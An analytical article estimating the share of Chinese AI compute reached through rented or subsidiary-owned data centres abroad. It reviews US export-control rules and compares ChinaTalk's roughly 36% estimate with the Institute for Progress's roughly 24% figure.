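# How much of China's AI compute is reached through data centres abroad

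## What it means to reach compute abroad, and why Chinese companies do it

AI compute is the computing capacity of specialised chips used to train and run AI models. At home, Chinese companies use chips designed by Chinese firms, legally imported chips, and smuggled American chips. They also use chips in other countries, mainly Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they reach over a network and usually rent. This route is important because US export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China but for years left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips elsewhere. Published estimates put the foreign share at about a quarter to well over a third of the compute available to Chinese companies.

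### Using a chip from another country

A cloud customer rents computing power over the internet without handling the hardware. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, considers rented compute more than sufficient for training the most advanced models and for most commercial work. Tan names a few uses that need a chip on site, such as autonomous weapons.

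Training means feeding large amounts of data into a model while an algorithm scores the outputs and adjusts the model to improve them. For a large model, this can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips have to sit close together because they constantly exchange intermediate results. The customer can be anywhere, since it can send data and code to the data centre and receive the trained model back as a file of numbers. Using the trained model to answer requests, called inference, can happen on other chips in another country, so a company can train a model in Malaysia and serve its users from Beijing.

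Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS Holdings, told Asia Times that the rules stop chips from entering China, but "you can export your data to train your model" and then bring the model home. The data can be sent over a network or carried by hand. Asia Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data to use on servers they had rented there.

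Chips differ in speed, so estimators often count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure arithmetic speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. Ten chips that are each half as fast as an H100 count as five H100e.

Chinese companies go abroad mostly because they cannot get enough good chips at home. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported, according to Techzine's summary, that offshore training had grown steadily since April, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies leasing capacity in Southeast Asia. People involved said companies also went abroad because demand for training was growing faster than Chinese infrastructure. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans, could still train at home.

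Chinese government policy also pushes companies towards compute abroad. When the Trump administration said in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first. Asia Times links this preference to the demand for Nvidia chips in Singapore and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor.

### What US law restricted, up to mid-2026

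The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, blocked Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, called the policy a landmark in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The ban covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. A year later BIS extended it to the A800 and H800, versions that Nvidia had adapted to stay within the first limits.

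The second rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), added a test based on the buyer's headquarters. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, even if the chips were going to another country. (The same test applies to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo.) On renting, BIS only asked for comments on what further regulation might be warranted when a cloud customer develops a large model with potentially dangerous uses. The law firm Covington noted in *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) that the rule put no restrictions on cloud providers.

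Renting compute fell outside the export controls because of an older interpretation of the law. In 2008 a company asked BIS how the export regulations applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered that providing computing capacity was not subject to them, since the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. Providers therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. However, a provider who sent the customer controlled software was exporting that software, and an American provider needed a licence if it knew that the service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Cloud companies have based their compliance on this interpretation for nearly twenty years, as the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

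In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers: 18 allies with free access, about 120 countries under tighter limits, including Singapore and Malaysia, and a last group that included China. Tan considers it a limited step towards restricting cloud access as well. The rule formally took effect on 13 January, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Snyder's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). BIS said the rule "would have stifled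 American innovation" and had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status, according to the compliance-data firm Kharon.

On the same day, BIS published the closest thing to a limit on renting that existed before late 2026. Under its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a company may need a licence to supply chips or services for training models on behalf of Chinese firms, but only if it knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS warned companies not to try to escape the requirement by ignoring the facts. It also said it could blacklist foreign firms that had broken no rule. The policy did not cover a Chinese internet company training an ordinary commercial language model in Johor.

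Congress has tried to widen BIS's powers. The House passed a first Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the *Remote Access Security Act* page of the bill tracker The Lobby. The text the House approved, the U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access, as it does for shipments, but would not ban anything by itself.

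The scope of that power was unclear even to its supporters. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the definition covered persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the approved text has no such list and refers to any foreign person. In May 2026, Tan still considered it an open question whether to restrict all foreign customers or only Chinese ones. By then the bill had gone to the Senate, which had not passed it.

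In January 2026, the month of the House vote, BIS loosened the controls on physical chips. From 15 January, it would review licence applications for H200-class exports to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The conditions include testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wrote in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the vote and the BIS change together sent mixed signals. For Chinese developers, they pointed towards somewhat more legal imports and possibly less renting.

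### Three arrangements, and how the rules treated them

"Compute abroad" covers at least three different things, and US rules did not treat them alike.

In *general cloud rental*, the ordinary case, a provider owns a large pool of chips and sells time on them to many customers, some of them Chinese. Under the 2009 opinion, selling this time was not an export, even when the data centre was in the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent in the United States too, though the evidence is thin, and supposes they prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

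*A dedicated cluster* is one that a non-Chinese operator builds for a single Chinese customer, often under a multi-year contract. The arrangement is commercially close to ownership, since the operator would not have bought the chips without that customer, but it looked like cloud rental in legal terms. The company receiving the chips was not Chinese, and BIS was not enforcing any licence requirement for shipments to such a company in Malaysia or Indonesia. BIS could have attached conditions on remote access to the export licences it issued, but according to Tan it had not historically used that authority. In May 2026, Tan called these rentals perfectly legal. BIS took a stricter view of their legality in its November 2026 rule, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments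 contestable.

*A subsidiary's own facility* is a data centre, or a set of servers in someone else's building, that belongs to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The headquarters test applies directly here, and exporters have needed a licence since November 2023. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) responded to the 2023 rule in *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, which treated the problem of Chinese cloud providers' data centres abroad as already dealt with.

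The headquarters requirement for the most advanced chips stopped working, at least in practice, after the Diffusion Rule moved it from its original section of the regulations into the new worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS stopped enforcing that scheme in May 2025, exporters could question whether the requirement still applied. Baker McKenzie's lawyers wrote at the time, in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, that it probably did. BIS confirmed this only a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the agency was merely clarifying requirements in place since 2023.

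In the meantime, Nvidia's best chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the number of chips is unclear. Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* cites industry estimates of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but it doesn't say who made them or how, so the figure is weak evidence. The article is mainly about what the guidance meant for local builders, and it predicts little damage because the largest contractors mostly serve cloud companies from outside China.

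The guidance also lets "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice, if they otherwise comply with the regulations. BIS did not define the term. The chips that Chinese subsidiaries had installed by the end of May 2026 therefore probably stayed in use, and any count of compute abroad should include them.

### The case for and against allowing rental

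Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, argued for restriction in the House debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." A rented chip trains a model as well as a purchased one. According to Tan, supporters of restriction add that rental weakens Washington's bargaining position over chip sales to China, because a permit to buy a less advanced chip is worth less to a company that can rent a top one. They also say rental helps Chinese developers catch up with the American companies that paid for the original research.

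The main argument for letting Chinese developers keep renting chips abroad is that it gives Washington leverage, because it could threaten to cut them off. Tan points out that Washington can carry out this threat only once. Doing so early would give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip industry, and perhaps to retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025. American firms also make money by selling the chips and some of the cloud services. Renting may also let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, though it is unclear how much, because cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work.

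Some of these arguments are weaker than others. Opponents of restriction warn that Southeast Asian data centres would turn to Chinese chips, but Tan concedes that Chinese suppliers are severely short of chips to export in the near term. CSET advised against restricting American cloud providers, arguing that few Chinese companies were likely to use them to reach controlled chips while the gap between Chinese computing hardware and the rest of the world's stayed relatively small. The move offshore in 2025 suggests that Chinese developers now find the gap large enough to justify using data centres abroad.

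Both sides need to know how much compute is involved. If the share reached abroad is small, cutting it off would cost American firms little and barely slow Chinese developers. If it is large, Washington has a stronger threat and American firms have more revenue at risk. Individual cases are not enough to judge this, which requires comparing the total reached abroad with everything Chinese companies have at home. Tan observes that one start-up's 2,300 rented chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but also reports a Tencent contract for 15,000.

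### The offshore share

The offshore share is the compute that Chinese companies reach abroad, divided by all the compute available to them:

offshore share = R / (D + L + S + R)

R is the rented compute abroad. D is domestic compute, from chips that Chinese companies designed. L is compute from foreign chips that China imported legally, either before the controls or under licence since. S is compute from restricted chips smuggled into China. All four have to use the same unit, such as H100e, and refer to the same date.

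Chips in a subsidiary's own facility abroad belong in R even though nobody rents them, because the question is how much compute Chinese companies reach outside China. Chips that Chinese customers rent inside the United States belong in R for the same reason. An estimate based only on rental contracts will miss the subsidiary's chips.

Some estimators report offshore compute as a "boost", meaning a percentage of the compute Chinese companies have at home, instead of as a share of their total. If the companies own three units at home and rent one abroad, the boost is 33% and the offshore share is 25%. In general, a boost of b corresponds to a share of b / (1 + b). The two figures are close when the boost is small (a 10% boost is a 9% share) but differ more as it grows (a 100% boost is a 50% share).

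Leaving something out of the denominator has a similar effect. If smuggled chips make up half a unit of the three at home, an estimator who leaves them out divides the one rented unit by three and a half instead of four, and the share rises from 25% to about 29%.

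## Counting chips by source: the ChinaTalk estimate of April 2026

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, has estimated all four terms of the offshore share. In April 2026 its analyst Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that China had obtained by each route and the chips that Chinese companies could reach in other countries. His total, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, was about 2.8 million H100e. Zakaria did not calculate an offshore share, but his medians imply about 36%.

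For the conversion to H100e, he uses each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse number format common in AI work.

### The three sources inside China

Zakaria is most confident in the count of legal imports, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Most of his chip numbers come from the research group Epoch AI. Before the first controls in October 2022, Chinese buyers obtained about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s, or 62,000 H100e. The A800 and H800 added about 155,000 H100e over the next year. Nvidia then sold China almost 1.5 million H20s, but each is about 15% as fast as an H100, so they add 224,000 H100e. AMD's chips add another 22,000.

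The legal total is a little over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and China's share of the sales is hard to isolate. Nvidia made the later models only for China. Zakaria left out the H200 orders still waiting for approval.

Zakaria's figure for smuggled chips, 452,000 H100e, is the sum of estimates for two years. The 2024 estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, whose model extrapolates from known smuggling cases and gives a median of around 140,000 chips. He counts each of these chips as one H100e, since smugglers have little reason to take risks for weaker chips. This probably overstates their computing power slightly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the same CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e, because about a third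 of the chips in it were older A100s.

Zakaria's own simulation for 2025 gave a median of 312,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000. He expected more smuggling than in 2024, partly because Nvidia was now shipping its Blackwell chips in large numbers, and one of them, the B200, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The US ban on the H20 had also left Chinese companies short of chips for inference.

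Chinese-designed chips are the largest source inside the country, at about 904,000 H100e (560,000 to 1.1 million). Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of this, with roughly 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, comes next with about 470,000 chips sold, but these are slower and equal only 70,500 H100e. Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon, Hygon and five smaller firms supply the rest. Company reports make the number of chips fairly easy to estimate, but Zakaria is less sure how fast the chips are, especially Huawei's.

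### How Zakaria simulated the compute reached abroad

Nobody publishes comparable figures for rented chips. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him. He therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges.

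The estimate relies mainly on dedicated clusters in Southeast Asia, such as the one in Johor that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, and projects for Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in the region. Zakaria gave each project a range of possible sizes. The range is narrow where someone has confirmed the number of chips, as with the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, which rents about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. He did the same for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, using tender documents and other reports. He then applied a multiplier, also given as a range, to account for undiscovered access.

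In one run, to use invented numbers, the program might draw 500,000 H100e for the Southeast Asian clusters, 200,000 for everywhere else and 1.4 for the multiplier. The result would be 700,000 × 1.4, or 980,000 H100e. Each run draws new values, and the median is the middle result of many runs. Zakaria's median was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

ChinaTalk released the code with a table of inputs and a file of explanations. The article gives neither the range for each site nor the size of the multiplier, but it identifies the ByteDance–Oracle cluster as the biggest variable and Southeast Asia as the largest contributor. A 10% error in a multiplier that applies to the whole sum changes the result by 10%, which is more than the same percentage error in the size of one cluster would change it.

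The best-documented deals account for little of the total. If INF Tech's chips are each as fast as a B200, they come to about 5,750 H100e, or 0.6% of the median. The $1.2 billion Tencent contract that Tan reports, for 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider, comes to 37,500 H100e, less than 4% of the median. Most of the million H100e must therefore come from clusters for which Zakaria could give only a size range, or from the multiplier.

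### From the counts to an offshore share

With the medians in thousands of H100e, the calculation is:

offshore share = 1,026 / (904 + 460 + 452 + 1,026) = 1,026 / 2,842 ≈ 36%

By the same figures, remote compute adds about 56% to the 1.8 million H100e inside China. It is larger than any one of the three other sources but well short of the three combined, although ChinaTalk describes it as surpassing all of them.

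The 36% share is very uncertain. The table shows how the share changes when one source moves from the bottom to the top of its range and the other three stay at their medians.

| Source | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Offshore share, from low end to high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 37% to 35% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 40% to 27% |
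| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 41% to 34% |
| Compute reached abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 25% to 50% |

The share depends most on the remote figure, which alone can move it from a quarter to a half, and next most on the smuggling figure. Epoch AI's higher median of 660,000 smuggled H100e, for example, would lower the share to about 34%. If all four sources were at the extremes of their ranges, the share could be as low as 17% or as high as 61%, but it is very unlikely that all four estimates are that far off in ways that push the share in the same direction.

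ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, has that coincidence built in, because it is the sum of the four low ends and the sum of the four high ends. If the errors are independent, some of them should cancel out, and a 90% interval would run from roughly 2.2 to 3.9 million. Zakaria, however, is confident only that the total is right within an order of magnitude, and would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that.

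The simulation's 36% also includes data centres in the United States, so the third-country share is lower, though how much lower is unclear. If American data centres held a tenth of the remote compute, it would be about 32%, and if they held a quarter, about 27%. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer to rent outside the United States, which suggests a smaller deduction, but he too has little evidence on American data centres.

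### How far to trust the remote figure

The multiplier is the weakest part of the method. It stands for rentals that have left no public trace, so Zakaria had nothing to measure it against. He considers the least understood part of the subject to be Chinese use of neoclouds, which are newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. He had heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for access, but did not know how many neoclouds had agreed. A few large contracts with them could put the true figure well above his median, but if most neoclouds refused, the multiplier may be too high.

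A simulation cannot correct for this, because its results follow from the ranges its author chose. Running it more times makes the result smoother but adds no evidence about how many chips Chinese companies rent.

Zakaria's smuggling estimate shows how much such ranges can depend on press reports. His first median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e. He raised the lower bound on smuggling after reports of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, and the median rose by 30% to 312,000. The offshore share fell by only about one percentage point as a result. But the remote figure also rests largely on press reports, and increasing it by 30% would raise the offshore share from 36% to 42%.

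It is also somewhat unclear what the million H100e measures. ChinaTalk describes it as compute that China can reach remotely, and says American customers could presumably use some of it too. A Chinese customer with a dedicated cluster has nearly all the chips it can reach. In an ordinary cloud, a Chinese company may rent only a few of the thousands of chips available to it. Counting all of them would make the offshore share too high.

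The dates may not match either. The smuggling estimate runs to the end of 2025, and the figures for several small Chinese chipmakers stop in the middle of that year, but the article gives no date for the remote compute. If the remote compute figure includes clusters that were still under construction at the end of 2025, the share for that date would be too high.

Other problems suggest that the rented clusters in Southeast Asia could hold more than 36% of working compute. Zakaria did not subtract chips that had burned out, and his count for China starts with chips sold in 2020. The rented clusters contain newer chips and have an operator to maintain them. He also doubts that all the compute inside China is as useful as its H100e figure implies. Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and Chinese chips may not reach their advertised speeds. The H20 is an exception, since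 its large memory bandwidth makes it better at inference than its H100e figure suggests. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* returned to this problem, restated the total as 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e, and warned that a single total is an incomplete measure.

A reader of the original article suggested checking the domestic estimate against a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The comparison depends on the number format used for the official figure, which the reader did not give. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so the official figure would equal roughly 1.6 million H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the figure would equal about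 800,000 H100e. Combined with Zakaria's remote median, these figures give offshore shares of 39% and 56% respectively. The 16-bit result is much closer to ChinaTalk's count, but it is unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips.

Two other estimates offer limited support. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI workloads require and also reached about 2.8 million H100e. He and Zakaria did not compare numbers until they had finished. Corvino's estimate covers only the total, so it cannot show how much of that compute is abroad. For the remote part, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates 670,000 H100e from reported rentals and considers this similar to Zakaria's million. Her figure is a third lower, and with Zakaria's other medians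 it would give an offshore share of 27%.

### Does distance prevent training?

Zakaria thinks Chinese companies probably cannot use the remote compute for large-scale training "due to latency requirements" (latency is the time data takes to cross a network). If he is right, the 36% greatly overstates what compute abroad contributes to new Chinese models.

A reader disputed this in a comment below the article, arguing that latency between China and a foreign data centre should not prevent training or be the main obstacle to most inference. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably the larger barrier to training.

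The reader has the stronger argument on latency. Even at the speed of light in a fibre-optic cable, a signal takes about 45 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Johor and back. That delay would severely slow a training run split between the two places, but a company that rents a whole cluster in Johor doesn't need to split the run. Zakaria's remote compute is spread over several continents, so latency would be a problem for anyone who tried to join all of it into one machine, but no developer needs to do that.

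Chinese companies were also already training abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models there, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in the Financial Times report of November 2025 (published in full by The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025). A year later, people familiar with Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The length of that delay suggests that Moonshot could use its overseas compute to develop models.

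The evidence that data-export rules are a barrier is more mixed. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they have to adapt models to a local client's own data inside China. The rules still let them train a general model abroad on data they are allowed to export.

Moving that data can be slow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, the four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with training data each carried 15 hard drives of 80 terabytes, or 4,800 terabytes in total. A connection of ten gigabits per second would take more than six weeks to transfer that much, and the company feared that such a transfer would attract attention. Once the data had arrived, the distance to Beijing no longer mattered much.

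For inference, 45 milliseconds adds little to the seconds a chatbot often takes to answer. But Chinese companies increasingly use Chinese chips to serve users at home and use data centres in Southeast Asia to serve customers overseas, the Financial Times found. So some of the compute in Zakaria's remote figure probably serves people outside China.

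## The Institute for Progress estimate: about 24% now, and a rising share

In October 2026, six months after ChinaTalk's count, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published an estimate with a larger total and a smaller offshore share. IFP estimated that Chinese AI companies get about 24% of their compute by renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia and other countries, and about 22% from smuggled chips. The Wall Street Journal reported both shares on 26 November. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026) relayed them, along with IFP's forecast for the following year, in *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*.

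IFP expected China's total compute to grow from 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027, and the part reached abroad from 1.0 million to 2.8 million. The forecast extends the trend from before November 2026, when BIS restricted rentals, so it shows what would probably have happened without the new rule.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, gives the same four numbers but treats the 4.6 million as what China has today. The figure is more likely for the end of 2026, because ServerNews also says the total will nearly double in 2027.

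IFP added up the same four sources as ChinaTalk, and its forecast implies these offshore shares:

end of 2026: 1.0 / 4.6 ≈ 22%

end of 2027: 2.8 / 8.8 ≈ 32%

IFP's remote figure is almost the same as ChinaTalk's, but its remote share is lower because it counts 3.6 million H100e inside China, twice as much as ChinaTalk. IFP looks about a year further ahead, which explains part of the difference.

Neither press account gives an interval for any of these figures. ChinaTalk's range for remote compute was 0.6 to 1.8 million H100e. If IFP's estimate of one million is just as uncertain, its share for the end of 2026 could be from 14% to 33%, even if its figure for compute inside China is exactly right.

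It is also unclear what IFP counts as Chinese access. Both accounts describe cloud services or rented chips, so the estimate may leave out chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries own. Adding 200,000 H100e of subsidiaries' chips, for example, would raise the share from 22% to 25%. IFP's figure of a million may or may not include rentals inside the United States.

### Why 24% and not 22%

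Rounding does not explain the difference between the headline share and the share the forecast implies. The highest share consistent with the rounded figures is 1.05 / 4.55, or 23%. A 24% share would require about 1.1 million H100e abroad, or a total of only about 4.2 million.

The 24% may describe an earlier date, such as the month IFP published it. In that case the offshore share fell by two percentage points in late 2026 and was then expected to rise by ten in 2027. That would be an odd pattern, though it could happen if Chinese companies installed unusually many chips at home at the end of 2026.

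The two shares may also have different denominators. The Institute for Progress describes the 24% once as a share of Chinese AI companies' compute and once as a share of China's. If the 4.6 million H100e includes about 400,000 in universities and government data centres, leaving those out would raise the share to 24%.

Or IFP may have averaged the shares from a simulation like ChinaTalk's. As an invented example, suppose three runs put 0.6, 1.0 and 2.4 million H100e abroad, with 3.6 million at home each time. The shares abroad are then 14%, 22% and 40%. Their average is 25%, above the middle run's 22%, because the high run pulls it up. Estimates of rented compute often have a long upper tail like this, so averaging seems to me the most likely explanation, although the actual numbers fit all three explanations.

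The difference amounts to about 100,000 H100e, which is small next to the uncertainty in the remote figure.

### Where the growth would come from

IFP expected about 65% of the compute in 2027 to come from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews. That is about 5.7 million of the 8.8 million H100e. If all 2.8 million H100e that Chinese companies reach abroad comes from American-designed chips, the forecast implies roughly 2.9 million H100e of American-designed chips inside China. The other 3.1 million H100e there would be Chinese-designed.

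For the end of 2026, smuggled chips are 22% of 4.6 million H100e, or about 1.0 million. Legal imports have to come from other estimates. ChinaTalk counted about 460,000 H100e, excluding the H200s that Washington began to allow in December 2025. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since then. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so legal imports total about 0.5 million H100e.

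| Millions of H100e | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| American-designed chips in China | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-designed chips in China | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 | 4.2 |

The first and last rows are IFP's own figures, and the middle two are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. On these numbers, American chips account for about three-quarters of the growth, and the chips abroad alone for 43%.

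The offshore share rises only because IFP expected remote compute to grow by 180% in a year and compute inside China to grow by 67%. If both had grown by 67%, remote compute would have reached about 1.7 million H100e and the share would have stayed at 22%. If remote compute had instead doubled to 2.0 million H100e, the share would have risen only to 25%.

An extra 1.8 million H100e equals about 720,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or 48 times the 15,000 in Tencent's contract. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Grunewald. Meeting the forecast would take more than five times as many in a single year, though fewer if operators bought chips more powerful than the B200. The 32% is therefore much less certain than the 22%, which is already based on an unreliable count.

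However, there are good reasons to expect slower growth at home. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI considers the main obstacle to Chinese production to be a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to have less than 4% of the combined computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide. An earlier IFP paper put China's output of AI chips at 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. A Chinese company that wanted many more chips in 2027 would probably have had to look for American ones.

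Huawei may do somewhat better than IFP assumed in that paper. IFP did not expect a Huawei chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026, Huawei said its Ascend 960DT training chip would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But an earlier launch doesn't remove the memory shortage, so it may not add many chips.

### "Almost half" of China's compute

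On 11 November 2026, Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute." IFP's two shares add up to 46%, and ChinaTalk's medians give 52%.

Grunewald's statement is weak support for IFP's figures because it may rest on them. IFP had published in October, and its 46% closely fits "almost half". Grunewald also co-wrote *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the source of the CNAS estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with Tim Fist, who was also IFP's director of emerging technology policy.

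None of this proves that Grunewald took the number from IFP. But even if he calculated it himself, the people who estimate Chinese compute share a good deal of evidence. ChinaTalk used the CNAS median for 2024, and Epoch AI drew on parts of the same work for one of its two smuggling estimates. Agreement between their estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

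An estimator can calculate the combined share without knowing whether a chip is in China or abroad, which is an advantage over the offshore share. This helps with Megaspeed, for example, because the location of some of its chips is disputed. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips, and US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips.

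If Chinese companies use those 50,000 chips, the chips count towards the combined share wherever they are. But counting them as smuggled instead of rented would lower IFP's offshore share by about one percentage point if they were H100s and by nearly three if they were B200s. Counting them as both would make the combined share too high.

정's headline gives 46% as the share of China's AI compute that depends on Nvidia chips. That is too low because it leaves out the Nvidia chips that China imported legally. With those included, the share is probably about 55%. The 46% is the share that depends on renting and smuggling.

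### Testing the smuggled part

IFP's figure for smuggled chips, about 1.0 million H100e at the end of 2026, also affects the offshore share. Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 was 660,000, so smugglers would have to bring in about 350,000 more during 2026 to reach IFP's figure. That is close to the 312,000 that ChinaTalk estimated for 2025, so IFP's figure seems reasonable by this test.

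Much of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate must be an allowance for undiscovered cases. Epoch built a database of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, which added up to almost 300,000 H100e. It then adjusted that total down for false or exaggerated claims and up for cases that reporters and investigators had missed.

The true figure could also be higher than IFP's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so the equivalent number of H100s depends on the type of chip. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at most, and one with eight B200s about 14. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s, or about 840,000 B200s, which equal 2.1 million H100e. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers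 cooling and other overheads, the range might be 0.9 to 1.6 million H100e.

IFP's estimate of 1 million smuggled H100e is near the bottom of both ranges. If the figure were 2 million and everything else stayed the same, the offshore share at the end of 2026 would be 18% instead of 22%, but offshore and smuggled compute together would make up more than half of China's total. More smuggling would therefore strengthen Grunewald's broader claim, even though it would lower the share that is rented.

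### Differences between companies, and IFP's policy case

Companies differ widely in ways the national share does not show. In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which people were discussing in early December 2026, IFP reports that the five largest American developers have on average about ten times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones. Renting compute abroad helps Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, narrow the gap.

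ByteDance's offshore share is therefore probably well above 24%. DeepSeek's may have been well below that in late 2025, when it could still train at home on its stockpile of Nvidia chips. The average doesn't show these differences, but losing foreign data centres would hurt some of China's best developers much more than others.

According to ServerNews, the United States as a whole has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. If China's total includes rented chips, and Chinese companies use those for training as much as their other chips, losing all the rented chips would raise the American advantage to about 20 times.

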